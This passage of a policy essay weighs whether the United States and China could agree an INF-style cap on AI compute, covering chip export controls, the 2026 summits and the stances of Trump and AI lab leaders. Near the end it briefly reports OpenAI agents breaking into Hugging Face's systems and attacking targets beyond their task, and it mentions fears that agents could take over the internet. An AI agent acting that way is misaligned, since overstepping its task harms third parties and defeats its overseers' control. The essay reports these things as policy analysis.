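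A limit of zero would have required China to destroy most of its missile force, while the United States, which had no such missiles left, would have destroyed nothing. The Soviet Union refused a similar deal in 1982, when the American missiles were still only planned. China's refusal therefore shows how it responds when the other side has nothing to trade, but not that it would always refuse.

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join talks on limiting all three arsenals. That July, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, but added that he knew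 this would not happen.

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, which is close to its lead in compute. Applied to compute, Fu's condition would mean a common ceiling near China's present holdings, so the United States would have to give up about 80 of its 90 units and China almost nothing. A freeze would do the opposite of what Fu asked for, because it would preserve the American lead.

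China has not softened this position since. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a replacement that includes China. But the declaration that he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen in November did not mention three-way cuts, which China has consistently rejected because its arsenal is so much smaller (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China's arsenal has roughly doubled since Fu spoke, so refusing has let it narrow the gap.

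China has, however, signed at least one treaty whose equal terms put it at a disadvantage. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996, prohibits all nuclear test explosions. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban would have left China permanently behind in test experience. China signed two months after finishing a last series of tests, when it presumably thought it had learned enough to keep its weapons working.

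This is weaker evidence than a treaty in force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban, and it falls outside McGuire's rule about two-country agreements because many countries took part. Still, it suggests that China can accept second place in something once it has enough for its own purposes. But nobody knows how much compute is enough, and the amount a leading developer needs keeps rising.

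### Equal rights and human control

In any discussion of compute limits, Chinese officials can cite the principle that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China stated this principle in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which also opposes the use of technological monopolies to cut other countries off from AI supplies. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

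The principle resembles NATO's de jure equality. An equal ceiling would satisfy it, but a freeze would be hard to reconcile with it. A freeze applies the same rule to both countries but permits them different amounts, and a Chinese critic could quote the two numbers as Japanese officers quoted the naval ratio of five to three.

Some Chinese commentators suspect that the safety talks are a way to hold their country back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites such a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Thorbecke advises keeping talks about catastrophic risks separate from the economic contest. That would rule out both throttling and chip relief as bargaining tools.

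The Soviet example makes the suspicion worse. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone at a meeting in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to cooperate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. The remark fits what the strategists have written, though one remark proves little. Americans who cite the INF Treaty as an encouraging precedent may therefore remind Chinese officials of a reason to refuse a compute cap.

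The NIPP analysis reaches almost the opposite conclusion about Chinese motives. It argues that China knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up, which should make Beijing keen on AI arms control. The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the type of cap is clear, because a country that is behind has good reason to support a limit that falls on the leader and to oppose one that stops it from catching up.

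Chinese leaders talk about the risk of losing control of AI. At Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and AI is central to the plan. Officials who hold both views may want safer AI, but they have not said they would accept staying behind the United States to get it.

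*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Even if that is right, many different caps would count as mutual restraint. China could agree that some limit is better than none and still insist on a ceiling while the United States insisted on a freeze.

### What the meetings in Washington and Shenzhen settled

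The official talks of 2026 have avoided this argument by leaving compute out. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

The two presidents agreed at the White House to the dialogue and to a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the result, which differ. The American government named the new dialogue and promised a further exchange by November. The Chinese government said only that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", work together against misuse and keep the technology under human control.

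Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement extends one from 2024 on decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not the military agreement. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global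 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown in their September dialogue. The two governments instead announced what Lonergan considers confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents. She writes that the measures would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification.

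China's willingness to sign these agreements is weak evidence that it would accept a cap, because they don't set it back in the AI race. They may still be useful groundwork. The superpowers set up their hotline only after a crisis frightened them, whereas the United States and China have agreed to an alert channel without one. If a serious AI incident occurs, the two countries will have a way to discuss it, and the incident may also give them a reason to discuss limits.

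### Chips as payment

If China will not accept a freeze for its own sake, the United States could try offering something in return. The obvious offer is to relax American chip export controls, which Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the biggest constraint on their AI, according to McGuire. The wager above suggests that even a modest number of extra chips would do more to persuade China than a threat would.

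Washington has already loosened the controls, but not in exchange for anything from China. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China if they gave the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump had first asked for 20 percent. In December he allowed sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25 percent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

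The Carnegie Endowment found nothing that Trump had received from China in return for the chip sales. He had already won a trade truce from Xi that October without offering chips. The sales therefore gave away part of what the United States could have offered China for accepting a cap, because a country will not make concessions for something it can already buy.

It is also unclear how much China wants these chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. FDD reported that Beijing planned to limit purchases of some of the chips approved in December and to exclude them from domestic subsidies. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) concluded that China did not want what Washington was offering. Nearly a year later, Bessent described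 "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own supply. He was defending American policy, but his account is consistent with the earlier reports.

Yet Chinese companies would hardly buy smuggled chips and rent compute abroad if they had all the compute they needed. Most likely, the companies want American chips now, while the government wants to stop depending on them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's plan for a domestic supply chain long predates the American controls, and the government has signaled that foreign chips should only fill the gaps left by Huawei and other Chinese makers. The government may also be holding out for a better chip than the H200, still the most advanced one that Chinese companies can buy legally.

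The 1987 treaty removed a threat to the Soviet Union, and the United States would have needed years to replace the missiles it destroyed. Relief from chip controls, by contrast, would be a promise to keep selling, and Washington could break it at any time. China has reason to worry about this. The United States loosened its controls twice in 2025. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

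That move may have made relief from the restrictions more valuable to China, but it also gave Beijing another reason to rely on Huawei. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the restrictions as a new source of friction between the two governments.

Beijing would value relief more if it gave China access to foreign chipmaking equipment, or to the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of. Either would help China's chip industry, whereas imports of finished chips compete with it, though Washington would find such help much harder to take back. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop selling it finished chips, but Chinese engineers would still know how to make their own.

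## Whether the United States would accept a cap that binds it more

A common ceiling on chips and a ban on large training runs are the compute caps closest in form to the INF Treaty, because each sets one number for both countries. They are also the caps that would bind the United States most. In the worked example, a ceiling of 50 would require the United States to give up 40 of its 90 units, while China would keep all 10 of its own. A low limit on training runs would stop the United States from using its extra chips to train larger models than China can.

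### Overall strength and strength in chips

In 1987 the larger cut fell on the Soviet Union, which had more of the banned missiles but was the weaker country overall. Its economy was struggling, and it was behind in technologies that would matter in the next stage of the arms race. Today the United States has more compute and is also the stronger country overall, and compute is a main source of its lead in AI.

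According to RAND, having less compute means that China cannot use AI as widely, try as many research approaches or support as many leading companies, and that it has less to sell abroad. A low common cap would impose the same handicaps on the United States. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers also move to American laboratories partly because they get far more compute there.

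The SS-20 is therefore a poor analogy for American chips. Gromyko had called its deployment an error, and the Soviet Union could do without it. George Shultz thought that Moscow owed its superpower status to its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, so a demand that it give up most of them would have been closer to a compute cap on the United States. Even this comparison overstates how much the United States depends on chips, since it has many other sources of power. Its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack under any compute cap, much as Soviet strategic forces did after 1987, but they could not replace the income and research that the lost chips would have supported.

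The cut would also be harder because private companies own most American AI chips, whereas the Soviet government owned its missiles. The US government would have to make those companies switch off equipment they had paid for, and they would probably demand compensation.

A leading power has accepted the largest cut before. At the Washington naval conference, the United States offered to scrap far more tonnage than it asked Japan to scrap, but the treaty let it keep a larger fleet than Japan's. The United States might similarly accept a large cut in compute if the agreement left it ahead of China. That would require unequal ceilings, which would conflict with China's principle of equal rights to develop AI.

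### What the United States could afford

In an article for Forethought, Avi Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down. American laboratories are only a few months ahead in research, and China could close much of that gap quickly by stealing models or copying methods. But the United States also has about nine times as much compute as China, and Parrack expects that lead to last for years.

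The American advantage in compute is smaller between leading laboratories than between the two countries, presumably because more large companies share the American total. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and its research is about 1.9 times as fast.

The American laboratory could work modestly faster than its Chinese counterpart and still have much of its compute left over. It could match the Chinese laboratory's pace with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it spent twice as much compute on research as the Chinese laboratory, it would use 57 percent of its compute and work about 1.4 times as fast. If the two countries ended up with equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, which Parrack argues would allow several AI defenders for every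 Chinese AI attacker.

Parrack also doubts that rushing is faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be much slower. It would also give laboratories time to guard against theft.

Most of this argument depends on the United States keeping its chips. The table uses Parrack's figures to calculate American-to-Chinese ratios under a common ceiling. The calculations are based on the assumptions that American companies share any cut proportionally and that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

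| Arrangement | National compute | Compute of a leading laboratory | Its research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Pacing, with American research slowed to the Chinese rate | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 50, at signature | 5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Any common ceiling, once both countries reach it | 1 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

With pacing, the United States gives up research speed but keeps its ninefold advantage in total compute. A ceiling of 50 would leave it well ahead at first. But if China's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, China would reach the ceiling in about 20 months, though shortages of memory and good chips might delay this. The leading American laboratory would then be slower than its Chinese counterpart unless American companies pooled their research.

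The same limitation applies to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that the gap is growing, so the United States could adopt domestic safety rules and keep its lead. A rule requiring more careful model testing would barely reduce that advantage, but an equal ceiling would remove it. Parrack's point about theft would matter more under such a ceiling, because American companies would depend more on better methods, which China could steal.

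Another argument for restraint is that both countries face a shared danger. If advanced AI may escape its developers' control, a system built in either country could harm people in the other, so each country would gain if the other slowed down.

This is a good reason for a cap that restrains both countries, but a ceiling of 50 would restrain only the United States. American developers would have to cut back while Chinese developers could expand fivefold, including on the projects that Washington feared. A ban on training runs that both countries could carry out fits the argument better. The United States would still give up more, but it would get Chinese restraint in return.

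### The case against an agreement

Some opponents reject every version of a cap. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. They write that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers could ignore it. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

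They also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and inspectors would see no change in the inventory. Chips already get past existing controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They recommend that the United States act alone, denying China chips, tools, software and cloud access while developing its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that American and allied control of these supplies could last another five to ten years.

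Sean Durns adds two objections in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*. The first is that Washington might miss violations, because China broke up much of the American spy network there, starting about 15 years ago. The second is that elected officials who have supported an agreement are often reluctant to admit that it is failing.

The INF record partly supports these critics. Russia tested its banned 9M729 missile for six years before Washington publicly accused it of violating the treaty. But the Soviet Union destroyed its 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched, and the known violation came after inspections had ended. This history is a stronger argument for demanding continuous inspections than for refusing every agreement.

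Smuggling past export controls also weakens the case for denial, the alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. If officials can't stop smugglers today, some chips will still reach China under a policy of denial, and American inspectors have no right to look for them in Chinese data centers. A treaty could at least give inspectors that access.

Cheating would matter far more under a low cap than under a high one. China could not break a ceiling of 50 while it held only 10 units, so the American problem would be what China could do legally. If China secretly held five extra units, the United States would still be ahead by 90 to 15 without a treaty, but under a common ceiling of 10 it would be behind by 15 to 10. The current American lead protects the United States against hidden chips, and an equal ceiling would remove that protection.

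The columnist Marc Thiessen makes a different objection in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who argues that a country that falls behind in AI may be unable to catch up. In the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more. But better AI helps to build still better AI, so the leader could keep pulling away.

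If Brose is right, a temporary concession could have permanent results, and the United States should be very reluctant to accept an equal ceiling. But China would have the same reason to reject a freeze. Brose's argument also depends on a lead in models turning into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that military strength also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained people, and that a country can lead in one use of AI while trailing in another. That makes a small or temporary Chinese lead in models less frightening, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely give up most of its compute.

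Slower American progress might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, the cap's effect on progress would be less one-sided than its effect on chips. This benefit would fade as Chinese laboratories caught up and did more original research.

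### The White House

President Trump has rejected a slowdown because the United States is ahead. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, he told reporters that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details.

Two weeks later, just after meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes," such as global warming. He also opposed combining efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Both remarks appear in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Because he sees the American lead as the reason not to share technology, he is unlikely to accept a treaty that would end that lead.

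Trump's administration has preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It sets no limit on compute or on the pace of research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety.

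The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has sounded more open to cooperation. In November he said he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was proposing shared testing methods and warnings about incidents, though the phrase could describe an equal cap. Amodei has also said that Bessent believes a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

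The US government will restrain an American developer when it sees a security reason. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The department's decision hurt Anthropic, but it restricted access to American technology without requiring the United States to give up computing capacity.

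Congress is unlikely to push the president toward a cap soon. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Parekh notes, but a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so it would also need Republican votes. For the INF Treaty, Republican senators had a president of their own party arguing in favor.

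Public anger about data centers might help supporters of a cap, but it could also make a treaty with China less likely. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties are worried about electricity bills, water and farmland, and that many communities are trying to block construction. These complaints are mostly local and do not amount to support for a treaty. Soviet leaders once hoped that protesters in Western Europe would stop the American missiles without any Soviet concessions, and Chinese leaders might similarly hope that American towns will slow the growth of compute without any concessions from China.

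### Laboratory leaders who favor pacing

The best-known supporter of pacing does not want to give up the American advantage either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

- independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees;
- limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

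He wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". According to Bauschard, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. That limit seems to apply to a slowdown that China doesn't join, so an agreement with China could presumably allow a larger slowdown.

Amodei is clearer about what he would not accept in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and repeats that Washington should keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. He wants American law to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing.

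The speed limit would require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law, and that Anthropic has begun with 14 days. A single 90-day wait would be shorter than the American lead in models, which Wang puts at six to nine months, but repeated waits could together exceed it.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls. Mowshowitz supports them too, despite considering Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. In a policy paper about the world in 2028, Anthropic argued that successful safety talks with China were most likely if the United States had defended its compute advantage. The company's plan for cooperation therefore depends on preserving the gap that an equal cap would close. As a leading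 American developer, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping that gap.

In September, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, but accepting equal compute with China would go much further. A July appeal by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies was similarly limited. It asked the government to develop the ability to pace automated research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to draft guidelines for managing risks and to prepare verification, which would make a later cap easier without committing anyone to one.

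Parekh writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China throughout the year. A ceiling on American holdings would limit Nvidia's largest market, so both the companies that want to sell chips to China and those that want to stop the sales would probably oppose it.

### A danger worth trading for

The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union something it badly wanted, the removal of the Pershing II. To accept a larger cut in compute, the United States would probably need to fear something that only an agreement with China could remove.

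Loss of control is the obvious candidate. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit.

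But these agents were American. Moscow had to bargain for the removal of the Pershing II because it was an American missile, whereas Washington could regulate OpenAI without asking Beijing. Washington needs China's agreement only if it fears that Chinese developers will build something equally dangerous, or will pull ahead while American developers slow down. An incident in which a Chinese system harmed Americans would put Washington in a position much closer to Moscow's.

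Chinese cyberattacks seem a weaker candidate. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets, automating 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Dodge and Hochberg cite the case as a reason to distrust Beijing. Since the attackers used an American model, a cap on Chinese compute would not have stopped them.

The American lead could also be dangerous because of how China might react to it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A cap that let China catch up would reduce that incentive. The United States would be trading part of its lead for a lower risk of war. Critics would reply that this rewarded a threat, and that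 Washington could deter an attack on Taiwan by other means.

Gorbachev's belief in the danger gave him a reason to trade, even though American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range for a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership. Trump has treated the warnings about AI as exaggerated, so the danger does not yet give him a reason to trade, even if it is real. Garekar thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident. Even then, agreement might be slow, since the Soviet Union first reacted to the Pershing II by walking out of the talks and did not sign until four years later.
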